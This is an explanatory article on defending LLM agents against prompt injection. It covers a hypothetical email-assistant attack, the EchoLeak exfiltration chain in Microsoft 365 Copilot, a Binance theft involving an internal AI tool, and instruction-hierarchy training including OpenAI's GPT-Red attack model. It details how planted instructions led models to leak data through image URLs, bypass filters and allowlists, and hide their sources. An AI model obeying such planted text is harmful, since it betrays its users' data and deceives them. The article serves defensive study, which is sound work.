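# Layered security analysis of systems built on instruction-following language models

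## The three layers of defence and the attack they face

In a layered security analysis of software built on a large language model, the analyst examines each defence in turn to work out what it stops, what gets past it, and what still protects the system after it fails. Engineers have long analysed ordinary computer systems this way because they assume that any single safeguard will eventually fail. Language models need this analysis more than most software does because of how they take in text.

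A large language model is a program that predicts, piece by piece, how a text continues. Companies train these models to follow instructions and then connect them to tools such as a mail account, a file store or a web browser. An agent is a model that uses tools in repeated steps, reading the result of each step before it produces the next. An agent that summarises email has to read messages from strangers, and it may carry out instructions in those messages.

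### One sequence of text

Each time the model runs, the software around it assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, and material from the agent's memory or outside sources (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025, *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents*). The model receives the prompt as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which it processes text. Markers between the parts show whether the text that follows comes from the developer, the user or a tool. Developers intend these markers to set an order of authority, so that the model can use a tool's output as information but never follows instructions in it.

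Nothing enforces the ranking. The labels are tokens in the same sequence as the text they mark, and the model learned how to respond to them in training. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with an older problem, SQL injection, in which a visitor types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers solved that with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that it can never run the text as a command. A language model has no such separation between instructions and data. David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever prevent prompt injection completely. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* that OpenAI has conceded much the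 same about AI browsers.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that role labels have little influence on how a model internally represents the source of a text. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role labels and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recover the label from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only from the effect of the label itself. They then took 200 real conversations, relabelled the users' messages as tool output, and ran four models on them. The probe still identified the messages as user text, with an average probability of 76 to 88% depending on the model, which shows that the models internally represent text that sounds like a user as user text even when it is labelled otherwise.

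The same team linked this to the success of actual attacks. They asked an agent to summarise web pages containing a planted command to upload a private file, and varied the wording around the command while keeping the command itself fixed. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack success rate (here the share of attempts in which the agent uploaded the file) rose from 2% where the probe registered the command as least user-like to 70% where it registered it as most user-like. The probed models have 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger ones. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) calls the general failure "instruction boundary collapse".

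### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or developer. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the system. For example, a customer might get a shop's chatbot to drop its assigned task or reveal its hidden instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the text in a web page, document or email, where a model may read it while working for someone else, so the attacker doesn't need to use the system.

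Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the indirect form of the attack. They built a test application on OpenAI's models that could search, open web pages, read and send email, look into an address book and keep notes between sessions. It used prepared content and was not connected to real systems. In one demonstration, text planted in an incoming email led the model to look up the user's contacts and send them the same text, which their own assistants might then read. The team also steered Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, through text hidden in a page the user had open. Prompts that Bing's filter blocked when a user typed them got through when they were in retrieved content. The paper demonstrated these attacks on 2023 models and did not report success rates. Its more lasting observation is that once a model retrieves outside material,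 processing untrusted data comes close to running untrusted code.

Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Simon Willison, a programmer who did much to spread the term "prompt injection", complained about this (Willison, 2024). By his definitions, quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, jailbreaking attacks the safety filters built into the model, while prompt injection attacks an application that joins trusted and untrusted text. If the two kinds of text haven't been joined, the attack isn't prompt injection. The distinction is less clear in practice, and Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, allow that jailbreaking can be a subclass or a goal of prompt injection.

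For a defender, the useful difference between jailbreaking and indirect injection is who gets hurt and how. A jailbreaker is usually the user, who gets the model to write text it should have refused to write. In indirect injection, the user is the victim, and the attacker uses the user's access. A model that refuses every dangerous question may still forward a confidential file, because forwarding files is one of its ordinary functions.

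### What each layer can do

The instruction layer is the model itself, with its training and its prompts. Developers train models to give more weight to trusted instructions, and they mark outside content so that the model can distinguish it from those instructions. These methods only reduce the probability that the model will follow instructions planted in outside content. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) reviewed them and found evidence that they partly reduce risk, but found no general solution.

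The boundary layer consists of controls in ordinary software outside the model. Permissions determine which tools the agent may use. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and networks running code can reach. An allowlist permits only the listed destinations or actions. These controls apply the same rules whatever the model outputs, so manipulating the model does not help an attacker get past them.

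The monitoring layer checks inputs, actions and outputs to detect attacks and respond to them. It includes classifiers, logs, alerts and human review. A detector's performance is described by its miss rate (the share of attacks it lets through) and its false alarm rate (the share of harmless items it flags). Monitoring is useful beyond any single attack because an intruder normally needs several tries. David C therefore advises recording failed tool calls, which may reveal an attack early.

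A control that behaves the same way every time can still enforce the wrong rule. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) tests this with 33 attack variants and four programs that approve or refuse each action an agent proposes.

| Rule that the program enforces | Harmful variants admitted, of 33 |
|---|---|
| The tool must be on a list | 27 |
| Simple checks on the tool's arguments (recipient, file path and so on) | 18 |
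| Hardened versions of those checks | 6 |
| Permissions tied to the user's current task, with limits on where confidential data may go | 1 |

All four programs are deterministic. The weaker ones failed because their programmers had not foreseen the different ways an attacker can write the same harmful request.

The best rule, the task-bound program, blocked most of the attacker's actions without any change to the model. In runs with two small open-weight models, the models proposed the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of attack episodes, and the program let it through in 1.3% and 7.7%. The tests used a fixed set of attacks that did not adapt to the defence. This kind of rule does not stop harm that the policy permits, such as false contents in a report the agent was allowed to write, or a fraudulent link in an email it was allowed to send. More checking of arguments does not prevent that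 harm.

A classifier, by contrast, is probabilistic wherever it is placed. Engineers sometimes use a second model to judge each action before it runs. This judge belongs with monitoring rather than boundary controls, even if it can block actions, because its verdict is still a prediction. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) notes that prompt injection can manipulate the judge as well as the agent.

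Human approval combines deterministic software, which holds an action until someone approves it, with a human decision that is not deterministic. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a reviewer overseeing a fully compromised model with no other control in place. The reviewer initially missed one violating request in ten, and missed more as requests accumulated. A severe action got through in every episode, and in 92.6% of episodes when the simulation left out fatigue. The reviewer's miss rates were assumed, so these figures don't measure how real reviewers perform. But if a reviewer has any chance of missing a violating request, a patient attacker can keep sending requests until one gets through. A boundary control, in the form of a fixed cap on requests per episode, restored a limit.

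### A planted instruction in an email assistant

A purchasing manager uses an assistant that reads email, searches the company's private files and sends messages. Willison (*Prompt injection*, 2025) calls this combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate outward the "lethal trifecta", because a system with all three is open to data theft. A stranger posing as a new supplier sends the manager an ordinary-looking enquiry containing a sentence that tells the assistant to find the current price agreements and email them to an outside address. The manager then asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail.

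1. The message arrives, and a classifier scans it. It may quarantine the message. But OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that filters of this sort do not usually catch fully developed attacks, which now resemble the tricks that con artists play on people. Spotting one is about as hard as spotting a lie, often without the necessary context.
2. The software places the email in the prompt. If the model's training holds, the assistant summarises the enquiry, perhaps mentions the odd request, and the attack ends there.
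3. If the training fails, the model issues a search for the price agreements. Software that grants permissions task by task refuses, since a summary of email needs no file search. If the assistant keeps its full permissions all day, the search runs.
4. The model issues a command to send the file. A recipient allowlist stops it if the address is unknown. Díaz and colleagues describe a comparable rule, under which an agent that has just processed data from a known suspicious source cannot email anyone outside unless the user approves.
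5. The file has gone. Logs of what the assistant read and which tools it called let a security team trace the leak to the supplier's message, look for the same message in other mailboxes and cut off the assistant's access. They cannot bring the file back.

For this request, the boundary layer is the strongest of the three. But suppose the manager asks instead for a reply to the supplier, with figures from the company's files. The task now requires searching the files and sending a message to the person who planted the instruction, so a rule that permits the legitimate reply may also permit the theft. Díaz and colleagues acknowledge that sending an email after reading a document is sometimes what the user wants and sometimes a leak, and that it is hard to distinguish the two with a simple static rule. Information-flow control, which tracks where each piece of data came from and restricts where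 it may go, helps if somebody has labelled the price agreements as confidential. Otherwise the outcome depends on the model's judgement about which figures a supplier may see, and on whether the manager reads the draft before it is sent.

An attacker does not need a file either. Planted text can make the summary misleading without causing any forbidden action, so neither the permissions nor the allowlist would block it.

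One response is to limit what the agent can do. Meta's "Rule of Two", which Willison recommends, allows an unsupervised agent to do at most two of three things in one session: process untrusted input, access sensitive systems or data, and change things or communicate externally. The email assistant does all three, so it would have to work under supervision or lose one of these abilities, and either would make it less useful to the manager, who wanted it to answer the mail.

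### Combining fixed rules with judgement

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang argue that designers should first use deterministic controls wherever they can express a security property outside the model, because people can audit these controls and they do not depend on the model reasoning perfectly under attack. For instance, a model may propose a database query, but a separate program should decide whether to run it. Untrusted text may supply evidence or a draft, but it should never by itself authorise an external action. To address the remaining risk, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang add probabilistic controls that detect attacks or make them less likely to succeed.

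Willison accepts the first half of this but doubts the second. In his comments on Google's version of the combined approach, described in *An Introduction to Google’s Approach to AI Agent Security* (2025), he struggles to see why defences that cannot offer guarantees are worth adding. Simulations by Aljumaily and colleagues partly support him. Adding marked-up input and a detector to their best rule-based program cut the success rate of single attacks from about 4% to 0.3%. But the additions did not help against a fully compromised model, where 23.1% of episodes still contained some unauthorised action, though no severe one. They also reduced the agent's legitimate task completions by 4.5%.

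But in the same simulations, the 23.1% fell to 8.7% when a human reviewed permitted actions after the agent had read untrusted content. The reviewer could check what the rules could not, such as the contents of an email that the agent was allowed to send. On this evidence, a probabilistic control adds little against a determined attacker if it duplicates a good rule, but is worth having if it covers cases the rule cannot express. Xiang and colleagues similarly argue that some decisions depend too much on context for fixed rules, and that a model should make them only if the surrounding system strictly limits what it can see and decide.

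Other authors divide the field differently. Xiang and colleagues distinguish model-level, text-level and system-level defences, with prompt filters, output filters and the wording of the prompt all in the text-level category. Díaz and colleagues put rule-based policy enforcement in one layer and everything that relies on a model's reasoning in another, which groups the agent's own training with the classifiers that watch it. Testing and review support both layers. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) distinguishes only between probabilistic and deterministic defences. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list human approval among the deterministic controls, whereas Aljumaily and colleagues classify it as non-deterministic. The division into instruction, boundary and monitoring layers separates training from detection because they fail at different times. Training fails before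 the agent acts, so a detector can still catch the action or at least record it.

Five questions reveal these differences in any system. The answers are short for the email assistant when the manager asks only for a summary.

| Question | Answer for the email assistant |
|---|---|
| What can the attacker write? | Any email to the manager's address |
| What must the model judge? | Whether a sentence in an email is something to report or something to carry out |
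| Which rules hold whatever the model decides? | Tool permissions for the task, and the recipient allowlist |
| What can detectors and people observe? | Incoming mail, each tool call with its arguments, and any draft that awaits approval |
| What remains when each layer fails? | If the model fails, the permissions and the allowlist; if those are too loose, the model's training and the reviewer; if the detectors miss the attack, the other two layers, but no alarm |

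A tidy diagram is most likely to mislead on the last question, because one layer's failure can weaken another. Suppose the approval screen shows the manager the model's own description of the outgoing message. A compromised model can describe the theft as a routine reply, so the reviewer fails along with the model. The same planted sentence might also get past both the agent and a classifier built on a similar model, in which case multiplying their failure rates would make the pair look much safer than it is. An approval screen that shows the actual recipient and attachment, taken directly from the tool call, does not depend on the model's description.

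## The EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's Office programs, is much like the purchasing manager's email assistant. It answers employees' questions from their company's own material. For each question, the software searches the employee's mailbox, OneDrive storage, Office files, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chat history, and adds the most relevant passages to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Only employees can use Copilot, and it can read only what the employee can read. But anyone can email that employee, and Copilot searches strangers' emails along with everything else.

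In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research department of Aim Security, found that a single email could make Copilot leak confidential material to an outsider, and reported the flaw privately to Microsoft that month. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is Aim Labs' account of the attack. According to *EchoLeak*, a case study by Reddy and Gujral (2025), Microsoft had begun repairs by April and deployed the full fix on its own servers in May. The flaw became public on 11 June under the catalogue number CVE-2025-32711, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

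Microsoft said that attackers had not exploited EchoLeak and that customers did not need to do anything, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Most of the public detail comes from Aim Labs, which has developed a product to defend against this kind of attack. Reddy and Gujral worked entirely from published material and did not reproduce the attack.

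### Why the victim did not have to click

Unlike most phishing attacks, EchoLeak did not need the recipient to open an attachment or follow a link, because it used two things that the software did automatically.

1. The attacker sends an employee an email that contains instructions. The employee doesn't have to open it.
2. Later the employee asks Copilot a question about work. The retrieval software finds the email relevant and adds it to the prompt, next to internal documents.
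3. The model follows the instructions. It picks out sensitive information from the prompt and writes it into the web address of an image, which it includes in its answer.
4. The employee's browser displays the answer and requests the image. The address itself contains the stolen information, so the request delivers it to the attacker.

The employee still had to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the attacker's email. Retrieval software selects text that is relevant to the question, and an outsider can write an email to match likely questions. Aim Labs wrote one long email covering many common workplace subjects. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved it for questions on various topics, but he gives no success rate.

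The leak was also limited to the information in the model's context, which included the conversation so far, any documents retrieved for the question, and details such as the names of the user and the organisation. The attacker could ask for the most sensitive item in that context but could not browse the company's files at will.

### The safeguards one at a time

The first safeguard, part of the monitoring layer, was a classifier that scanned incoming content for prompt injection, which Microsoft calls a cross-prompt injection attack. Microsoft meant it to stop planted instructions before they reached the model, which depended on those instructions looking different from ordinary mail. Aim Labs used an adaptive attack, one designed against the particular defence in place. It wrote its email as though the instructions were for the human recipient and never mentioned AI. Ravia thinks such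 an email is difficult but not impossible to detect, and partly blames a shortage of realistic training data. Colleagues and suppliers also send each other instructions all day, so a classifier strict enough to catch this email would probably flag a good deal of legitimate mail too.

Once the email was in the prompt, only the instruction layer could have prevented the model from acting on it. The model, OpenAI's GPT-4, followed the stranger's instructions. Ravia points out that the ability to follow complicated, loosely worded instructions makes such a model useful at work but also makes this attack possible. Reddy and Gujral list a classifier, an output filter and browser restrictions among Copilot's defences, but nothing in the model's own training or prompt.

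The next defence was the output filter. Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, a simple notation for links, images and formatting, and the filter removed links to outside websites before the user saw them. This boundary control was meant to prevent the model from including a link with stolen data in its address. But Markdown offers several ways to write a link, and the filter recognised fewer of them than the program that displayed the answer. A link written in a notation the filter missed therefore reached the user and still worked. Aim Labs already had a usable attack, but it required the victim to click the link.

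Images can leak data without a click. A browser requests an image as soon as it displays the page, so the image's address can carry data out just as a link's can. Designers of chat windows therefore can't assume that displaying an answer is harmless. Microsoft's filter also covered images, but it had the same gap. This type of leak was already known. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Fixes Data Exfiltration Vulnerability in Azure AI Playground* describes it in another Microsoft product and mentions earlier fixes in Bing Chat and Anthropic's Claude.

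The last barrier was the content security policy, which a website sends to the browser along with the page. The policy lists the domains from which the page may load images, scripts and other material, and the browser blocks everything else. Like the output filter, the policy is a boundary control. It stopped the simple version of the attack, in which the model wrote an image address on the attacker's own domain, because the browser refused to load the image.

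The researchers then went through the approved domains. The list that Ravia reproduces has 29 different entries for images, and 11 of them cover every subdomain of a domain. One covers all of SharePoint, where any Microsoft customer can have a site, including an attacker. Aim Labs found a SharePoint function that would fetch an outside address, but only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A function in Teams did the same without an invitation. The browser sent its request to Teams, which the policy allowed. Teams then passed the request on to the attacker's server, which the policy could not prevent because it controlled only the request's first destination.

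Copilot also normally cites the sources for its answers, which might have led a careful user to the strange email. But the attacker had written in the email that its recipient should not mention it, and the model complied. Reddy and Gujral note that the whole attack would have looked like a broken image to the victim.

| Safeguard | Layer | Assumption | How it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Monitoring | Planted instructions look different from ordinary mail | The email read like a request to a person |
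| Removal of outside links | Boundary | The filter recognises every way to write a link | It missed some notations that the display software accepted |
| Handling of images | Boundary | Nothing leaves until the user clicks | The browser requested the image automatically |
| Content security policy | Boundary | A request to an approved domain ends there | A Teams service forwarded it |
| Citation of sources | Monitoring, but dependent on the model | The model names the material it used | The email told the model to leave it out |

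### More than a weak model

The model would have leaked nothing if it had ignored the email, but EchoLeak also depended on flaws in two of Microsoft's deterministic controls between the model and the outside world. Both controls ran exactly as programmed. The link filter's rule was incomplete, like those of the weaker programs that Aljumaily and colleagues tested. The content security policy approved too many destinations and didn't account for what the services there could do, even though an allowlist entry permits the use of every function at that address.

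Reddy and Gujral call the result a complete failure of the system's isolation mechanisms, which is a little harsh. The filter removed ordinary links and the policy blocked ordinary outside images, so Aim Labs had to find a way around each, and Ravia describes the search through Microsoft's services as tedious. But an attacker has to do this work only once. Ravia found no setting that a customer's administrator could have used to prevent the attack, so the same bypasses would probably have worked against most organisations that used Copilot.

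Copilot stayed within the employee's own permissions throughout, but this boundary control did not stop the attack. The attacker had no permissions, but the attacker's text was in the same prompt as documents the employee was entitled to see, and no rule governed how that text could make Copilot use those documents. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that untrusted text makes the model use trusted data without the user's explicit consent. He compares the email to a program with few rights that gets a more privileged program to do its work.

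Whether this deserves a new name is debatable. Willison regards EchoLeak as an extended variant of a leak already seen in a dozen products, and another case of his "lethal trifecta". Ravia would presumably reply that precise names lead to precise defences. His example is the stack canary, a specific protection that engineers could develop once they had distinguished stack overflows from buffer overflows in general. Willison is right that private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out were all familiar by 2025, but Ravia's term is still useful because it identifies something that software can check, which is whether outside text and internal data are in the same prompt.

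### Which fixes would have broken the chain

Reddy and Gujral propose many changes, and their grid shows which steps of the attack eight of them would stop. The grid is theoretical. They refer once to coverage "in our tests", but they state in the limitations section that they ran no experiments. Each proposal therefore has to be judged by working through the attack step by step.

Keeping outside email away from internal data would have broken the attack chain at the start. Reddy and Gujral write that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses mail from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects, but their grid lists the same measure as failing to stop the zero-click leak. The grid seems wrong, as long as the retrieval software enforces the separation. The model then never reads the planted instruction alongside anything worth stealing, so preventing the leak doesn't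 depend on later safeguards.

The separation would have to cover the whole conversation, though. Suppose an employee asks about a confidential project and then, in the same chat, asks for a summary of new mail. The second request brings in the stranger's email while the earlier answer is still in the prompt, so the software would have to start afresh or leave out one of the two. The separation would also make the assistant less useful. The purchasing manager could no longer ask it to compare a new supplier's offer with the company's existing price agreements, which is the sort of question people buy such an assistant to answer. Reddy and Gujral would let users include outside material on explicit request, but every such request would bring back some of the risk.

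A weaker version of the idea leaves everything in one prompt but marks the outside text with tags and tells the model not to follow instructions inside them. This depends on the model respecting the tags, although Reddy and Gujral describe it as a hard separation. The findings of Ye and colleagues on role labels give little reason to rely on the model doing so. Tagging would have made the attack less likely to work but would not have ruled it out.

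The attack can also be blocked at the point where data leaves the system. One option is a stricter content security policy, and the grid lists it as stopping the leak. The paper recommends allowing only the company's own domains and avoiding entries that cover every subdomain. But Teams is one of Microsoft's own domains, so a list that included the Teams forwarding service by its exact name would have followed this advice and still allowed the leak. The policy works only if no approved service will forward a request to an address the attacker chooses. Microsoft could have removed all such services from the list or changed them to refuse these requests. Either change would have stopped the zero-click attack, but not the version with a link, because a policy on images does not control which links a person can click.

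Much the same applies to a better link filter. If the filter had checked the answer as displayed, the choice of notation would have made no difference. But even a complete filter might have passed an image address at Teams if it counted Microsoft's own domains as internal. Removing every image the model writes, whatever its address, would have been safer. This alone would have broken the zero-click chain, though answers would have lost some useful pictures. Reddy and Gujral also suggest a signed media proxy, an intermediate server that loads an image only if its address has a valid, unexpired signature. The model cannot produce the signature, so this would have worked too, as long as the software did not automatically sign whatever addresses the model wrote.

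Human approval looks stronger in the grid than it would have been in practice. The paper gives a hypothetical prompt for approving a Copilot fetch from the attacker's website. In EchoLeak, the browser's request went to a Microsoft address, so a busy employee would very likely have approved it. The prompt helps only if the software works out the request's final destination and displays it.

The remaining proposals would only have made the attack harder. Better classifiers, a second model that checks inputs and outputs, and filters for known injection patterns all add obstacles, but an attacker may get around them, as Aim Labs got around the original classifier by rewording an email. Monitoring outgoing traffic might have revealed the leak afterwards, but a single image request was enough to complete it.

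Microsoft (2025) has since described several layers of defence in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*. They include hardened system prompts and Spotlighting, a technique that helps to isolate untrusted text from the rest of the prompt. Cyber Security News summarises further measures, including deterministic blocking of known ways to leak data through images and links, and explicit user consent for some risky actions. The blocking is more valuable than another classifier would be, because it doesn't depend on how an attacker words an email. But it covers only known methods, as Microsoft's old link filter did. Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Microsoft also added options to exclude outside communications from Copilot's answers in certain contexts. Where customers use them, these options come closest to the fix that would have stopped EchoLeak at the start.

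### The Binance theft of October 2026

EchoLeak caused no known loss, but attackers used one of Binance's own AI tools when they stole about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange in October 2026. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) summarises the company's published investigation. In September, a Binance engineer took part in a fake job interview and downloaded malicious software onto a work computer. On 20 October, the attackers used that computer to reach an internal AI tool, and used the tool to take over the machines of two colleagues who worked on the company's wallets. One of those machines held a token that allowed its holder to deploy software. On 29 October, the attackers used stolen credentials to deploy their own program, and the transfers began.

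The published findings contain little about the instruction layer. They include no explanation of how the tool gave the attackers control of the other machines, and no mention of prompt injection. The attackers may have manipulated a model, or the tool may have done what it would do for any employee. The findings provide more evidence about the boundary layer. The tool provided a path from one engineer's computer to those of the wallet team, and a credential on a laptop was enough to deploy software close to the wallets. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which suggests the old controls allowed too much.

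The security software on the engineer's computer missed the malware. An internal alert about large transfers did prompt an investigation, according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars. Binance suspended withdrawals, but this did not stop every transfer, and staff had to build new procedures to revoke the attackers' authorisations. The last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first. Binance got about $2.85 billion frozen.

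The EchoLeak attacker would have started with no access and needed the model to treat a stranger's email as an instruction. The Binance attackers already controlled an employee's computer when they reached the AI tool. If the tool mistook their requests for the employee's, better resistance to planted text would not have helped, but limits on which machines the tool could reach might have.

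## Training models to ignore planted instructions

The model behind Copilot followed instructions in a stranger's email much as it would have followed a request from the employee. AI companies now strengthen the instruction layer by training their models to distinguish planted instructions from users' requests. The newest models resist planted instructions far better than models from a year ago did.

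### The instruction hierarchy

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI set out the basic method in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They compared a language model to a computer that runs every program in kernel mode, with full access to the machine, so that a stranger's code can reach private data. Operating systems avoid this by giving programs different levels of privilege. Wallace and colleagues wanted models to rank instructions similarly and follow the higher-ranked one when two conflict. The developer's instructions rank first, then the user's, then text from tools and outside sources.

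*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes an attempt to train GPT-3.5 to ignore planted instructions, using artificial conflicts between three levels of text. The model learned first from examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely.

Some training examples pair a conversation containing conflicting instructions with the answer the model should give. For example, a developer sets up an email assistant, the user asks for a summary of the morning's mail, and one email contains an instruction to send a file to the email's author. The right answer is the summary the model would have written if the email hadn't contained that instruction. Training makes this answer more probable and sending the file less probable. Other examples contain lower-ranking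 instructions that don't conflict with any others, such as a user's request for the summary in French, and the right answer follows them. Without these examples, a model could do well in training by refusing most of what users ask.

Outside text is the hardest level to get right. A user may ask the assistant to carry out the steps in a colleague's document, but the same steps would be an attack if the user had only asked for a summary.

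OpenAI has since built a training set for this purpose, IH-Challenge, and tried it on GPT-5 Mini. OpenAI reports that the model's score rose from 0.84 to 0.95 on conflicts between system and user instructions, and from 0.83 to 0.95 on conflicts between developer and user instructions. The score for conflicts between system and developer instructions stayed at 0.86. Unnecessary refusals disappeared on the set's own test and hardly changed on another. The science and mathematics scores support OpenAI's claim that the model lost no capability, but its win rate in ordinary chat against an older model, o1, fell from 0.71 to 0.66 and its preference score from 0.46 to 0.40, so the training may have made everyday answers slightly worse.

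A ranking also depends on correct labels. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that once the surrounding software labels text as privileged, the model's training gives that text more influence. If the software mislabels an attacker's text as privileged, the training helps the attacker. Attackers can also forge the markers that separate roles, so that a tool's output looks like a message from someone with more authority. Given the role confusion that Ye and colleagues found, a model trained to obey users more than tools may obey a web page that sounds like a user.

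Academic groups have trained models using similar methods, and StruQ and Meta SecAlign are among the better-known results. How well any such training works depends on the attacks in the training data. A model trained only on crude attacks may not learn to recognise subtler ones.

### GPT-Red, a model trained to attack

Companies have traditionally found new attacks by red-teaming, which means paying people to attack the company's own system. People are slow to design these exercises and cannot produce attacks in the volume and variety that training needs. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that automates the work and can meet that need. OpenAI used as much computing power on it as on some of its largest runs of post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned to predict text.

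OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which opponents improve by competing with each other. Each round is a simulated task with fixed rules about what GPT-Red controls and what counts as a success. GPT-Red might control part of a file, a banner on a web page, the body of an email or the output of a tool. It writes an attack, observes how the defending model responds, and tries again.

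GPT-Red earns a reward when it causes a valid failure, such as a successful prompt injection. The defenders earn rewards for resisting the attack and finishing the original task, since they could otherwise earn them by doing nothing. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards, and GPT-Red has to find new ones. OpenAI used several different defenders, which should make it harder for GPT-Red to succeed by exploiting one model's quirks.

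By the end of its training, GPT-Red could break nearly every model it attacked, including GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used it to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6. The company keeps GPT-Red internal because anyone who obtained it could use it to attack models very effectively.

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human testers by rebuilding an existing prompt injection contest, using scenarios and goals that differed from those in GPT-Red's training. Both proposed attacks on GPT-5.1. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the people in 13%. OpenAI's announcement doesn't include how many attempts or how much time each side had, so GPT-Red may have done better partly because a program can try more attacks. That is little reassurance for defenders, since real attackers can use programs too.

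GPT-Red also attacked a real vending machine in OpenAI's office, run by an AI agent from Andon Labs. It first practised on a simulation that closely matched the real agent, where it could see which tools the simulated agent called. It then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals. It cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, had the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancelled another customer's order. Failed attempts against a copy leave nothing in the real system's logs, so the advice to watch for an intruder's early failures would not have helped here.

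### What changed in GPT-5.6, and what the tests left out

GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. It failed one-sixth as often on OpenAI's hardest test of direct injections as the company's best model from four months earlier, which The Hacker News identifies as GPT-5.5. OpenAI found no loss of general ability and no rise in needless refusals.

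Some attacks succeed more often than the average indicates. An early version of GPT-Red discovered what OpenAI calls "Fake Chain-of-Thought" attacks, which imitate a model's own intermediate reasoning. They worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI reports only that the rate is "below 10%", which could still be many times the overall average.

Indirect attacks, which matter most for an email assistant, succeeded much more often than direct ones. OpenAI added these results to its documentation in August, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives average success rates of 3.77% against Sol, 3.32% against the smaller Terra and 2.94% against Luna, the smallest. Sol failed about 75 times as often when the attack came through a tool or outside content as when it came from the user. One likely reason is that a chat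 model can treat a user's attempt to override its rules as suspect in itself, whereas an agent has to read and use the outside text that contains the attack.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, further limits both results to attackers who control only a single message. The test does not cover an attacker who writes to the purchasing manager over several weeks, with each email making the next look more normal. OpenAI does test conversations of several turns, but only for jailbreaks. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5 on those tests, so the improvement against planted instructions apparently did not carry over to attackers who work over several messages.

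Another gap is that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Red includes no results for instructions hidden in images, although agents that operate a computer often work from screenshots. The system card describes GPT-Red as particularly strong at attacks that use human-like strategies, so it is unclear how well the trained models resist attacks that no person would think to write.

The headline figure is also somewhat circular, because GPT-5.6 was trained on GPT-Red's attacks and then tested against GPT-Red. OpenAI kept the test scenarios separate from those used in training, so the model cannot simply have memorised them. But it had still been trained on many attacks from the same source, so a result against a different attacker is better evidence.

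### Scores for newer models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports further results from the same series of tests. Astra resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 99.79% of indirect ones. OpenAI released Astra in September 2026 and followed it with GPT-6.2 in November.

In October the press reported scores of 99.99% and 97.13% for GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model than Astra. The first matches OpenAI's figure for Astra, but the second is well below Astra's. 鲍, in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, attributes both to the system card that OpenAI published for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 7 October. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, gives the same numbers but takes the indirect-injection figures from a blog's analysis of the card. OpenAI defines the 99.99% test as covering only users who try to override higher-ranking instructions, although Cross describes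 it as covering commands in retrieved data. The score is therefore no evidence that an assistant can safely read email from strangers.

Converted to failures, the scores are easier to compare.

| Model | Direct attempts that succeeded | Indirect attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.05% | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.01% | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Sol (press reports) | 0.01% | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Luna (press reports) | 0.21% | 4.20% |

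OpenAI does not mention any production safeguards, such as classifiers that monitor the model, in its descriptions of these tests, so the figures probably measure the instruction layer alone.

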